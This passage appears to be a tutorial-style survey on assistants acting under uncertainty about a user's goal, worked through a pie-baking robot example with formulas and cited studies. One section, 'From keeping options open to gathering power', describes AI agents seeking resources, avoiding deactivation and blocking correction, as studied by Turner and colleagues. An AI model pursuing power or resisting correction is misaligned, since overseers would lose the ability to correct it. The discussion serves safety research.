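An assistant that takes a robust step therefore loses nothing, even compared with one that already knows the goal. The condition does not include the goals' probabilities, so the crust is still the right place to start even if the robot thinks cherry has a 2% chance when it really has a 20% chance.

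If Alice wants soup and soup is not on the robot's list of candidate goals, making the crust wastes three steps and some flour. No observation will correct the mistake, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. The designer can add a "something else" candidate with a small probability. The crust is then probably useful but no longer serves every candidate, which can decide between two strategies that would otherwise tie.

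The condition can also fail if the model leaves out something that the step uses up. Suppose the house has one block of butter, the crust takes all of it, and Alice likes a buttery crumble on her apple pie. The best plan for apple would save some butter for the crumble, so a crust that uses the whole block is not robust. A robot that does not keep track of butter will miss this.

Time can run out in a similar way. If Alice is about to leave for the airport, a robot that makes the crust first loses its only chance to ask her about the filling. The condition does not account for this problem because it compares the robot with an assistant that already knows the goal and so has no need to ask.

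### Steps that are cheap to undo

If Alice is late and the crust is ready, the robot has no robust work left. It could still get a head start on the most probable pie. Suppose a head start saves g if the guess is right, which has probability p, and loses u if it is wrong. Its expected value is

p × g − (1 − p) × u.

In the pie example, apple pie has probability 0.5 and saving one step is worth 0.5. Suppose also that the penalty is 0.1 for carrying unwanted apples back to the cellar and 1 for peeling unwanted apples, the example's figure for wasted ingredients.

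| Head start | Gain if Alice wants apple | Loss if she does not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the apples up from the cellar | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.20 |
| Peel the apples | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.25 |

The robot should fetch the apples but leave them unpeeled. Peeling them is worthwhile only if the probability of apple is above two thirds. Unlike the decision to make the crust, these decisions depend on the robot's probabilities, so they can be mistaken if the probabilities are wrong.

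### When the goal will arrive at an unknown time

Turner and colleagues analysed preparation in a model they call a delayed specification assistance game. The person reveals the entire reward function at a random time t. Before then, the assistant cannot learn anything about the reward function or affect when the person reveals it. Afterwards, the assistant follows a best policy for the true goal, so the only open question is what it should do before t.

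They proved that the best policy before the reveal maximises

E[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV̄(sₜ) ].

- E is the average over the possible reveal times and over the states that the assistant may reach.
- R̄(s) is the reward for being in state s, averaged over the candidate goals according to their probabilities.
- V̄(s) is the average of V*(s; θ) over the candidate goals. It measures how well the assistant could serve the person from state s once it knew the goal.
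- γ is the discount factor, so γᵗ reduces the value of everything that happens after a late reveal.

All the terms except the last add up what the assistant earns before it knows the goal. The last term is the value of being well prepared when the goal arrives. Turner and colleagues write it with a rescaled version of V̄ that they call POWER,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × (V̄(s) − R̄(s)),

which leaves out the reward for the current state because the assistant can no longer change it. QMDP, a shortcut for solving POMDPs, also relies on averaging the best values for each goal.

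In the pie example, suppose Alice names her filling after step 4. If the robot has made the crust and then waited for one step, it needs two more steps for any pie, so V̄ = 10 − 1 = 9. If it has already put apples into the crust, the value is 9.5 for an apple pie, which needs one more step. For any other pie the value is 10 − 2.5 − 1 = 6.5, because the robot has to start again and has wasted ingredients. If the probability of apple is 0.5, V̄ is the average of these, 8, so waiting is better by 1. Filling the crust early is better only if the probability of apple is above about 0.83.

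If every state has the same average reward, the assistant should consider only how well prepared each state leaves it, and if all states leave it equally well prepared, it should maximise average reward.

The problem becomes easier if the person has the same chance p of revealing the goal at every step. The assistant can then treat it as an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V̄(s)

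and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. If p is small, the assistant works mostly for the average reward. If p is large, it concentrates on being ready. Turner and colleagues recommend this model when a designer knows only the average waiting time, because it assumes the least about everything else. For an average of 20 steps, p would be 1/20.

They also checked whether the formula favours behaviour that people would consider careful. In one simulated grid, an agent heading for a goal square could push a crate into a corner and never get it out. In another, it could bump into a pedestrian. They compared an ordinary agent with one trained by attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method that penalises actions that change the agent's ability to pursue a set of random goals. They scored both agents on 1,000 other random goals, revealed at step 10.

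The AUP agent scored higher on 780 of the 1,000 goals with the crate but on only 493 with the pedestrian, a difference Turner and colleagues could not explain. Support for the formula is therefore uneven. The use of random goals is still interesting for an assistant whose list of candidate goals may be incomplete. AUP does not need the probabilities of different goals, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge are hard to specify.

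### From keeping options open to gathering power

An assistant that prepares for every possible goal might start to collect money, tools and influence, since these help with almost any goal. It might also resist being switched off. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved that in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation.

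Turner and colleagues accept that maximising POWER can be a bad idea. An assistant might prevent people from correcting it, or go too far away for them to reach it. Neither can happen in their model, because the time of the reveal does not depend on what the assistant does. The model therefore cannot show how an assistant would behave if it could block a correction.

In practice, they respond by penalising gains in ability, which AUP already does because it penalises changes in either direction. They also tested a version that penalises gains but rewards losses, and it led to the same behaviour in both grids. At least in these small worlds, careful behaviour did not require the agent to become more powerful. Turner does not claim that AUP reliably prevents power-seeking.

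The shared reward in an assistance game provides some protection too. If Alice would hate for the robot to buy all the flour in town, doing so has a low reward under every candidate goal that includes this preference, so it is not a robust step. But this works only if at least one candidate includes the preference, and a designer can easily leave out preferences that everyone takes for granted.

### Widening the person's options instead

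Another approach is to increase the person's options without trying to infer their goal. *Empowerment* is a measure of how much someone's actions affect what happens later. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), it is based on the mutual information between the person's present action aᴴ and a later state s⁺,

I(aᴴ; s⁺),

which is the amount of information that the action gives about the state. If someone chooses at random between four doors to four different rooms, the choice gives 2 bits of information about where they will be. If all four doors lead to the same room, it gives none. An assistant that moves a crate away from a door can increase empowerment without knowing which room the person wants to enter.

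The paper proves that high empowerment guarantees a certain level of average reward. The proof assumes that the person is approximately rational, can reach every state, and has goals spread evenly over all states. It also requires the assistant to look far enough ahead. The assumption about goals is unrealistic in a kitchen, where Alice is much more likely to want a pie than flour on the ceiling.

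The experiments used a simulated partner in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring the reward function | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

Empowerment did best in all three. But the method that inferred the reward function did little or no better than random actions, so a better inference method might still do better than empowerment. In the Coordination Ring, the empowerment assistant waited for its partner to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another, which increased the effect of its partner's action but left a second, nearly full pot unfinished.

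Empowerment can also conflict with what a person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child. They will have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant should not discourage them for that reason. On a smaller scale, baking a pie also reduces a person's options, because the flour and fruit could have become many other dishes.

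Other people may also lose options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) describe a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team nowhere to meet. They trained assistants to empower one user in simulated grids that also contained a bystander. In 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even with the same layout.

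### Working while an answer is on its way

An assistant does not always have to choose between asking and working. It can send a question and prepare until the reply arrives. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012), in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, showed how to choose the question and the work together. If the assistant asks question q and follows policy π while it waits, the expected value is

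c(q) + r(π) + E[ V(b′, s′) ].

Here c(q) is the penalty for asking the question, written as a negative number, and r(π) is the reward the assistant expects while waiting. The last term is the value of continuing with the new belief b′ from s′, the state the assistant is in when the answer arrives. An answer about the filling is worth little if the pie is already in the oven, so the best question and the best work to do while waiting depend on each other.

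They tested this on a simulated task in which an agent assembles a machine from three components. The agent chooses one of three types for each component and cannot change a choice later. Every step before the machine is finished carries a penalty. The agent can ask one free question at the start and receives the answer two steps later.

The agent that planned its question and its work together did best. It asked about a component it was unsure of and meanwhile chose types for components it was more certain about. An agent that asked a question but otherwise kept to its original plan came second, because it had sometimes committed to a choice before the most useful answer could arrive. An agent that never asked came third. An agent that asked and then did nothing until the reply came did worst, because the two lost steps outweighed the benefit of the answer.

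### What the assistant learns by watching

An assistant can also pick up evidence about the goal while it prepares, without having to ask. On TalkRL, Shah described a robot that begins by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is useful whatever happens next. While doing this, it sees someone collecting ingredients for baking, so it fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

Freedman, Levine and colleagues simulated a similar situation in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020). A person working alone needed 10 steps to make a blueberry pie, and an ideal team needed 6. The robot just watched during the first two steps, then worked out which dish the person was making and joined in. The pie was still ready after 6 steps, so watching caused no delay in this case.

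Too much caution can make help less useful, though. In another simulation by Freedman and colleagues, a robot could start helping with breakfast at once or first watch what the person did. The less risk it was willing to take, the less effort it saved the person. This comparison favours bold robots, because each run ended when the robot made a serious mistake, so the results leave out the work of fixing it. A robot that has work to do that serves every likely goal can do better than guess or stand idle, because it can watch the person while it works.

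The robot may even learn enough by watching that it doesn't need to ask. The running example excludes this kind of learning, but suppose Alice is in the kitchen while the robot makes the crust. There is an 80% chance that she takes out blueberries if she wants blueberry pie, and a 5% chance that she takes them out to eat if she wants a different pie. If the robot sees her take them out, the probability that she wants blueberry pie rises from 0.3 to 0.24 / 0.275, or about 0.87. The expected loss from a wrong guess is then 0.13 × 4.5, or about 0.57. This is less than the penalty of 1 for a question, so the robot should make a blueberry pie without asking.

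If the evidence arrives gradually, the robot also has to decide when to stop waiting for more. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, studied a choice between a known reward and an uncertain one that the decision-maker learns about through noisy measurements. It was often best to delay the choice, especially when the options looked similar and waiting was cheap. But each measurement adds less than the one before. After j measurements with noise σ, the next one can improve the expected reward by at most

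σ / √(2πj(j + 1)).

With σ = 1, this limit is 0.28 after the first measurement and 0.04 after the tenth. Once the penalty for waiting for the next measurement exceeds this gain plus the penalty for going to the chosen reward, further measurements are not worth waiting for. Wang and colleagues also found that if measurements are clearer from some places, it is often best to move there before deciding. A kitchen robot could likewise roll out its dough where it can see which fruit Alice takes.

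### Preparing first in the pie example

In the running example, if the robot prepares first, it makes the crust in steps 1 to 3, asks Alice about the filling, and then fills and bakes the pie in steps 4 and 5. This schedule works in both cases because in case B Alice comes home just as the crust is ready.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps spent waiting for Alice | 0 | 0 |
| Steps spent making the pie | 5 | 5 |
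| The right pie | +10 | +10 |
| Penalty for all steps | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Penalty for the question | −1 | −1 |
| Total reward | 6.5 | 6.5 |

In case B, preparing first earns 1.5 more than asking first. In case A, the two strategies tie because Alice answers immediately, so the pie is ready at the same time whether the robot asks before or after it makes the crust.

The tie depends on Alice answering immediately. Suppose she is home but takes two steps to reply. A robot that asks first and does nothing until she replies finishes after step 7 and earns 5.5. A robot that makes the crust before asking also earns 5.5, because it then has to wait with an empty crust. If the robot asks at the start and makes the crust while Alice is thinking, it finishes after step 5 and earns 6.5. Slow answers are therefore a reason to ask early, although a robot that asks later may first see which fruit Alice takes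 out.

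## Guessing and accepting correction

An assistant can skip the question and put its best guess in front of the person. It then works in a loop:

1. Choose the action with the highest expected value under the current belief.
2. Show the person the result.
3. Treat the response, including silence, as evidence and update the belief.
4. Repair the result if the new belief calls for it.

In the pie example, the robot makes the crust in steps 1 to 3, as it does when it prepares first. At step 4 it adds apples instead of asking Alice what she wants. The apple pie comes out of the oven after step 5, and Alice either accepts it or names another filling.

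| | Alice wanted apple | Alice wanted another filling |
|---|---|---|
| Steps until she has the right pie | 5 | 10 |
| The right pie | +10 | +10 |
| Penalty for all steps | −2.5 | −5.0 |
| Alice's effort and the wasted ingredients | 0 | −2.0 |
| Total reward | 7.5 | 3.0 |

Apple has probability 0.5, so the expected reward is 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 5.25. This reward is the same in cases A and B because the robot does not need Alice until the first pie is ready.

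Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculate the value of acting in two parts, which in simplified form are

first attempt + P(correction) × (second attempt − penalty for the correction).

The robot's first attempt is worth 2.0 on average: 5 for the pie, minus 2.5 for the steps and 0.5 for ingredients that may go to waste. Half the time, Alice corrects the robot, and its second attempt earns 7.5, minus 1 for her effort. This adds 0.5 × 6.5 = 3.25 on average. More than half of the strategy's value comes from the chance to correct a mistake.

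### What the response tells the assistant

Alice can respond to an apple pie in several ways, and each changes the robot's belief differently. The chances of silence in this table are invented for illustration.

| Alice's response | Apple | Blueberry | Cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (belief before she responds) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "No" | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "No, I wanted cherry" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Silence, if she objects to every wrong pie | 1 | 0 | 0 |
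| Silence, if she objects to half of all wrong pies | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Silence, if she praises 80% of right pies and objects to 10% of wrong ones | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

A bare "no" rules out apple but doesn't change the relative odds of the other two fillings. If the robot then guessed blueberry, it would be wrong 40% of the time, with an expected loss of 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8. Asking has a penalty of only 1, so the robot should now ask, "Blueberry or cherry?" With bare refusals, the whole strategy is worth 4.75 instead of 5.25.

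To interpret a response, the robot has to consider what else the person could have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every correction as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed them. Each option leads the robot to behave in a certain way, and the person is more likely to choose options that lead to better behaviour:

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β × r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′; θ)).

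Here C is the set of options, r(c; θ) is the reward for what the robot does after option c, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. A higher β means the person chooses more reliably. In the off-switch game, for example, the person can only stop the robot or let it carry on. Outside the game, they could also speak or push it onto a different path, so Jeon and colleagues point out that the kind of correction they choose is evidence too. The method's weakness is that the robot may be wrong about which options the person had in mind.

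The same formula helps the robot interpret silence. If Alice objects, she gets a pie worth 10 minus the correction cost of 4.5, so she gains from objecting only if the pie in front of her is worth less than 5.5 to her. If she really wanted blueberry and an apple pie is worth 5 to her, the formula with β = 1 gives a 62% chance that she objects. If the apple pie is worth nothing to her, as in the running example, the chance is over 99%. Her silence therefore suggests that the pie was good enough, but not necessarily that it was the one she wanted. A robot that misses this difference may keep baking apple pies when she would prefer blueberry.

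In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021), simulated teachers corrected a robot only when its action fell short of the best one by more than a set amount. When that amount was too large, the corrections stopped and the robot could not improve further.

Some people use silence to mean "wrong". Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, had people train an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. They classified 227 participants by how they gave feedback: 125 usually rewarded right moves and ignored wrong ones, 93 responded to both, 6 punished wrong moves and ignored right ones, and 3 rarely responded at all. A learning method that inferred the trainer's feedback habits reached perfect behaviour in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a method that assumed trainers usually respond to both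 kinds of move. People probably object more readily when an assistant gets their dinner wrong than when an animated dog makes a mistake, but an assistant still shouldn't assume that silence means approval.

An assistant can make a user's silence less ambiguous by saying how it will interpret it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which telling trainers how the agent would read their silence changed what that silence meant.

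A correction may also contain a mistake. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) presents a method for household agents to check a user's factual claims before learning from them. If Alice says that she wanted cherry pie and that the cherries are in the fridge, the robot can look in the fridge. It can't check which pie she wants in a comparable way, and she is the best authority on that.

### When the best guess is a compromise

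The action with the highest expected value isn't always the best one for the most probable goal. Suppose the robot could also bake a mixed-fruit pie, worth 7 to Alice whichever filling she wants. In the one-attempt version of the example, an apple pie is worth 5 on average, so the robot should bake the mixed pie, even though it isn't the best pie for any filling she might want.

The chance of a correction changes this result. In the full example, the robot earns 7 − 2.5 = 4.5 for the mixed pie, because Alice accepts it and the job ends there. It earns 5.25 for the apple pie, because she will correct it if it is wrong. An assistant that expects corrections can therefore make a bolder guess. The robot would also learn almost nothing about Alice's favourite filling from the mixed pie, because she would accept it whichever filling she preferred.

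An answer in words can be a compromise too. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked language models who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions, while GPT-5.4-mini named only the actor from the 1947 original. The list covers more of the versions the user might mean, but the user has to find the relevant line. The experiment's scoring did not penalise length, so it favoured this kind of compromise.

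### Corrections made by acting

People sometimes correct an assistant by acting instead of speaking, and the assistant has to work out what the action meant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows how this can fail in a game where a person and a robot take turns placing four blocks. The person has one of two shapes in mind. Once two blocks are stacked, one shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. Each right block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

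Suppose the robot assumes that people build as if they were alone. Someone who wants the side shape would always place the third block at the side, and someone who wants the L would do so half the time. If the robot's probability for the side shape is b, seeing a block at the side raises it to

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2, the new probability is only 0.33. The robot still expects an L, so it puts its own block on top and completes the L. If the person places the third block on top, the robot takes this as proof of the L and completes it at the side. Whenever the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the L, no move by the person leads to the side shape. Modelling the person as more rational does not help, because the calculation already assumes perfect rationality.

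The paper's solution is a robot that expects people to consider how it will interpret their moves. Its reasoning has four stages:

1. A person working alone chooses any block that fits their shape.
2. A simple robot interprets moves on that assumption and usually, but not always, makes the best reply.
3. A person who foresees the simple robot's replies chooses the move with the best expected result.
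4. The actual robot assumes that it is dealing with the person in stage 3.

Suppose b = 0.2 and the simple robot's replies are as reliable as in the paper's figures. Someone who wants the L can then expect 1.76 from a block on top but only 1.32 from a block at the side, because the side block might mislead the simple robot. They therefore choose the top, while someone who wants the side shape still does better with the side. As a result, a block at the side makes the actual robot certain that the person wants the side shape, whatever it believed before.

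This depends on the simple robot's occasional errors. If it always made its best reply, someone who wanted the L would get the same result from either move, so the two moves would no longer differ in meaning.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that this single round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies if each goal has moves that no other goal shares and choosing those moves does not reduce the reward. The proof applies in the limit of perfectly rational players. The experiments are calculations for the two-shape game, without human builders, so they do not show whether people would choose their blocks this way.

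That matters because the robot can do worse with someone who doesn't. If the L really has probability 0.8, the game's rewards give these averages for the last two blocks:

| | Robot that assumes people build as if alone | Robot that expects signals |
|---|---|---|
| Person builds as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Person chooses moves as signals | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The paper acknowledges earlier doubts about robots that rely on signals, but argues that such a robot still gives people more control because it responds more strongly to what they do. This is an advantage once people have learned what their moves will convey. Alice can avoid the problem by saying "cherry".

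### Four conditions for relying on correction

Guessing and accepting correction works only if the person notices the error, is still there to object, and can object easily, and if the assistant can undo what it did.

Alice will notice cherries missing from a pie, but many errors are harder to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified the fault when it caused a visible failure, but when the code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed it, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for automatic checks, reports that only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers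 stopped a clearly dangerous command. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If people miss an error, it remains, and their silence makes the assistant more confident in the wrong goal. Stating the guess openly, as in "I've assumed you want apple", can help because it shows Alice what to check. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes a rule for OpenAI's models under which it may be better to state an assumption that the user can correct than to ask a trivial question.

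The person also has to be there when the result appears. If Alice had to leave after step 5 with whatever pie was ready, the strategy would be worth only the 2.0 from the first attempt. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, people described giving an agent a task and then doing something else. One watched YouTube while the agent worked. An agent that continues unsupervised can build a lot on its first wrong guess, so a late correction may require it to redo hours of work.

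Objecting also has to take little effort. If correcting the robot took 4 points of Alice's effort instead of 1, K would rise to 7.5 and the expected reward would fall to 3.75. She would also put up with any pie worth more than 2.5 to her, so the robot would get fewer objections and learn less from her silence. With the Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained, a player could object by breaking one or two wrong blocks and leave the rest to the assistant. Participants praised this behaviour and rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

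Finally, the assistant has to be able to undo the error. In the Minecraft game, a misplaced block loses one point and removing it earns the point back, so a repaired mistake wastes only time. Other mistakes can't be repaired so easily. In the file-deletion example from Garber and colleagues, running the older code on the wrong computer only fails to delete the files, but running the newer code there would crash the computer, so the assistant asks only about the newer code. The OpenAI rule makes a similar exception when a wrong assumption would have serious consequences, and its examples of actions that may be hard to reverse include making a financial transaction and sending an ex a text meant for a spouse. An assistant can often still guess in such cases if it separates the guess from the irreversible step, for instance by drafting the text and showing it to the user before sending it.

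## When each strategy wins

In the pie example, the three strategies have these expected total rewards:

| Strategy | Case A: Alice is home throughout | Case B: Alice comes home after step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Prepare first | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Guess and correct | 5.25 | 5.25 |

A robot that already knew the filling would earn 7.5, because it would need five steps and no question. In case A, asking first and preparing first tie because Alice answers at once, so each loses only the penalty of 1 for the question. Guessing loses 2.25 on average, because half of the first pies are wrong and each wrong pie lowers the total by 4.5.

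In case B, the robot that asks first loses a further 1.5 by standing idle for three steps. Its total loss of 2.5 is slightly more than the loss from guessing, so asking first falls to last place.

### Two separate choices

The strategies differ in when the robot learns which filling to use (before or after it makes the crust) and how it learns this (from a question or from a correction).

| | Before making the crust | After making the crust |
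|---|---|---|
| From a question | Ask first | Prepare first |
| From a correction | Announce a guess, and start unless Alice objects | Guess and correct |

The table includes a fourth strategy, in which the robot says "I'm going to make an apple pie" and Alice speaks up only if she wants something else. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives a similar example. A user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant lists what it intends to book, including its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights. It then invites corrections and asks whether to go ahead.

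Suppose in case A that Alice loses 0.3 by listening to the announcement and another 1 if she corrects it. The robot then earns 7.5 − 0.3 − 0.5 × 1 = 6.7 on average, slightly more than by asking. If she loses more than 0.5 by listening, an ordinary question is better.

Asking first and guessing differ both in when the robot starts work and in how it learns the goal, so comparing them directly can be misleading. In case B, the guessing robot gains 1.5 by making the crust while Alice is out and loses 1.25 by relying on a correction instead of a question, so guessing beats asking first by 0.25. Preparing first gets the same gain without the loss.

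### A question or a correction

Suppose the crust is ready and Alice is at home. Let p be the probability that the robot's best guess is right, and c the penalty for a question. Asking earns 7.5 − c, and guessing earns 7.5 − (1 − p)K. Guessing is therefore better when

(1 − p)K < c, or p > 1 − c/K.

With c = 1 and K = 4.5, the robot should guess if p is above about 0.78. Its probability for apple is only 0.5, so it should ask. If a correction is less trouble than a question, the robot should guess however unsure it is. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a program that asked fewer questions when users could easily correct it.

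*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *expected regret* for what someone can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. If the robot acts on its best guess, its expected regret is (1 − p)K. In the paper's model of how people choose, the probability of asking rises smoothly with expected regret, so someone near the break-even point will sometimes ask and sometimes act.

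Their model also includes an option that suits every goal. Suppose a customer asks a bartender which drinks are available, and the bartender does not know whether the customer wants a cocktail or a soft drink. Naming only the likelier kind earns 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, which happens with probability ε. Listing everything always helps but earns 1 − δ. The expected regret of the better option is the smaller of ε and δ. A short menu makes δ small, so a question is worth very little even when the bartender has no idea what the customer wants.

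The mixed-fruit pie is the same kind of compromise in the kitchen example. Such a compromise is better than asking if it falls short of the right result by less than c. A mixed pie worth 7 to Alice falls short by 3, so the robot should ask. If she valued it at 9.5, the robot should bake it without asking.

### Before or after the shared steps

If Alice is out, preparing beats idling by the delay that it avoids:

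penalty per step × number of shared steps that fit into the wait.

The robot gains 0.5 by starting on the crust if she comes home after one step, and 1.5 if she comes home after three. The gain is still 1.5 if she stays out for ten steps, because the robot has only three shared steps to do.

In case A there is no wait to fill, so other considerations have to break the tie. Alice might not want a pie at all. Suppose that the crust is useless with probability r. By making it first, the robot would then lose 2.5, consisting of 1.5 for three steps and 1 for ingredients. On the other hand, Alice might name the filling unprompted while the robot works. If she does so with probability q, preparing first saves the penalty for the question that often. Preparing first is better when

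q × 1 > r × 2.5.

With q = 0.3, this holds if r is below 0.12.

Preparing first saves less when the evidence is weaker. Suppose Alice never names the filling, but the robot might see her take out blueberries, with the same probabilities as earlier. The robot sees this 27.5% of the time, and it then loses 0.57 by guessing blueberry instead of 1 by asking. The average saving is 0.12, so preparing first is better only if r is below 0.05.

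Preparing also has to stop at the right moment. Gulati and colleagues give an upper limit on what an answer is worth at time t:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

VOI is the value of information, and C(t) is the share of the steps so far that depend on the missing information. While the robot makes the crust, C(t) is zero, so the answer can be worth up to its full value of 2.25. Once the robot adds apples to the crust, one step in four depends on the filling, so the answer can be worth at most 1.69.

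The actual value falls further. If the robot asks after adding the apples, the answer saves it one step of baking and Alice the effort of a correction, but only in the half of cases where apple is wrong. The answer is therefore worth 0.5 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75, which is less than the penalty of 1 for asking. A robot that has missed the right moment to ask by one step should finish the apple pie without asking.

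This moment can come later for other kinds of information. In the experiments by Gulati and colleagues, information about which data to use was still somewhat useful until about halfway.

### Errors that are hard to undo

The harder an error is to repair, the surer the robot has to be before it guesses. The penalty of 100 in this table is invented.

| If the first pie is wrong | K | Guess only if p is above |
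|---|---|---|
| The robot swaps the filling in one step and wastes nothing | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| The robot bakes a second pie | 4.5 | 0.78 |
| There is no flour for a second pie | 11 | 0.91 |
| The fruit makes an allergic guest ill | 100 | 0.99 |

If the robot guesses wrong and has no flour for a second pie, it loses the 10 points for the right pie and 1 point for wasted ingredients. In the top row, K is so low that the robot should guess apple even though that guess is right only half the time.

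An assistant can sometimes move to a higher row of the table by changing how it acts. In another example from OpenAI, a user asks for help deleting old promotional emails, and the assistant suggests archiving them instead so that the user can recover any that turn out to matter. Backing up files before changing them works the same way.

OpenAI tells models that act on a user's behalf to minimise the expected irreversible losses from a misunderstanding when the goal is unclear. This is stricter than the break-even formula, which treats a lost hour and a lost file alike if they are equally bad. A 0.5% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the penalty for a question, so the formula recommends guessing, while OpenAI's rule favours asking. The extra caution makes sense if the assistant is likely to underestimate rare disasters, because the formula needs an accurate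 value for K.

Preparation is also harder to justify when it can't be undone. If the penalty for a useless crust were 10 instead of 2.5, because the crust used up butter that Alice needed for something else, a 30% chance of hearing the filling without asking would justify making the crust first only if r were below 0.03.

### A person who may leave or come late

Suppose that in case A Alice might go out before the crust is ready and return only to collect the pie after step 5. If she leaves without naming a filling, a robot that prepared first has to guess with no chance of repair. It earns 2.0 on average instead of 6.5, a loss of 4.5, which happens to equal K. If ℓ is the probability that she leaves this way, asking first is better when

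ℓ × 4.5 > q × 1.

With q = 0.3, a 7% chance of her leaving is enough reason to ask now. If she certainly won't name the filling unprompted, any chance of her leaving is enough.

Guessing becomes more attractive if Alice is late coming home, because a robot that prepares first has to wait with an empty crust, while one that guesses can fill and bake it. If she is two steps late, preparing first earns 5.5 and guessing still earns 5.25. This lowers the probability above which the robot should guess from 0.78 to 0.56. A longer delay doesn't lower it further, because a robot that guesses then also has to wait for her, with a finished pie.

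### Questions that cost more

With the probability of apple at 0.5, the robot should ask as long as c is below 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. Suppose, though, that questions cost more because Alice is busy. Correcting a wrong pie is then likely to cost her more too. If a question and a correction each cost her an amount b, then K = 3.5 + b, and guessing is better only when

0.5 × (3.5 + b) < b, or b > 3.5.

So a busy person is a weaker reason for guessing than it first appears.

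The penalty also depends on the question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) counts every question as one unit of attention. It adds as much as one more unit if the question is hard to read, and as much as another if it was not worth asking, for example because the user had already given the answer. A clear, necessary question therefore carries about a third of the penalty of a confusing, pointless one.

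Further questions usually bring smaller gains. In simulated customer-service tasks, AI agents' questions added an average of 3.5 points of reward, on a scale of 100, per unit of attention, but those beyond a limit of three added only 1.8. Zhang and colleagues use such figures to calculate a break-even value of attention. The limit is better for users who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit, and worse for others.

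Frequent questions can also make the answers less useful. OpenAI warns that users who are asked to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. Each new question then protects them less but still interrupts them.

### Several open questions together

A pie involves other choices besides the fruit. Suppose the robot is 80% sure of the fruit, 80% sure that Alice wants sugar instead of honey, and 80% sure that she wants a lattice top. Suppose also that these preferences are independent and that any wrong choice means baking a new pie. With only one choice open, the expected loss from guessing would be 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9, slightly less than the penalty for asking. But the robot gets all three right only 51% of the time, so the expected loss from guessing everything is

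(1 − 0.8³) × 4.5 = 2.2.

Asking three separate questions would carry a total penalty of 3, which is more than the expected penalty for guessing. But if 0.7 of each question's penalty is for interrupting Alice and 0.3 is for having her read and answer it, one message with all three questions has a penalty of 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.6. The robot should therefore ask all three together, even though none of them would be worth asking alone.

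This advantage shrinks if the combined message is hard to understand. Zhang and colleagues give questions lower scores for bundling several requests. Bundling can also force the robot to ask some questions before it has had a chance to learn the answers by watching. OpenAI recommends agreeing on the scope of a complex job at the start, settling the most consequential uncertainties while avoiding unnecessary exchanges. For the pie, the robot might ask about the fruit and the top but choose the sweetener itself if Alice would happily eat either version.

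### Horvitz's thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a similar choice in LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings in Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability p that they wanted to see their calendar or make an appointment. Depending on p, it did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.

Each option has one value if the user wants the help and another if they do not. These values are invented and use Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

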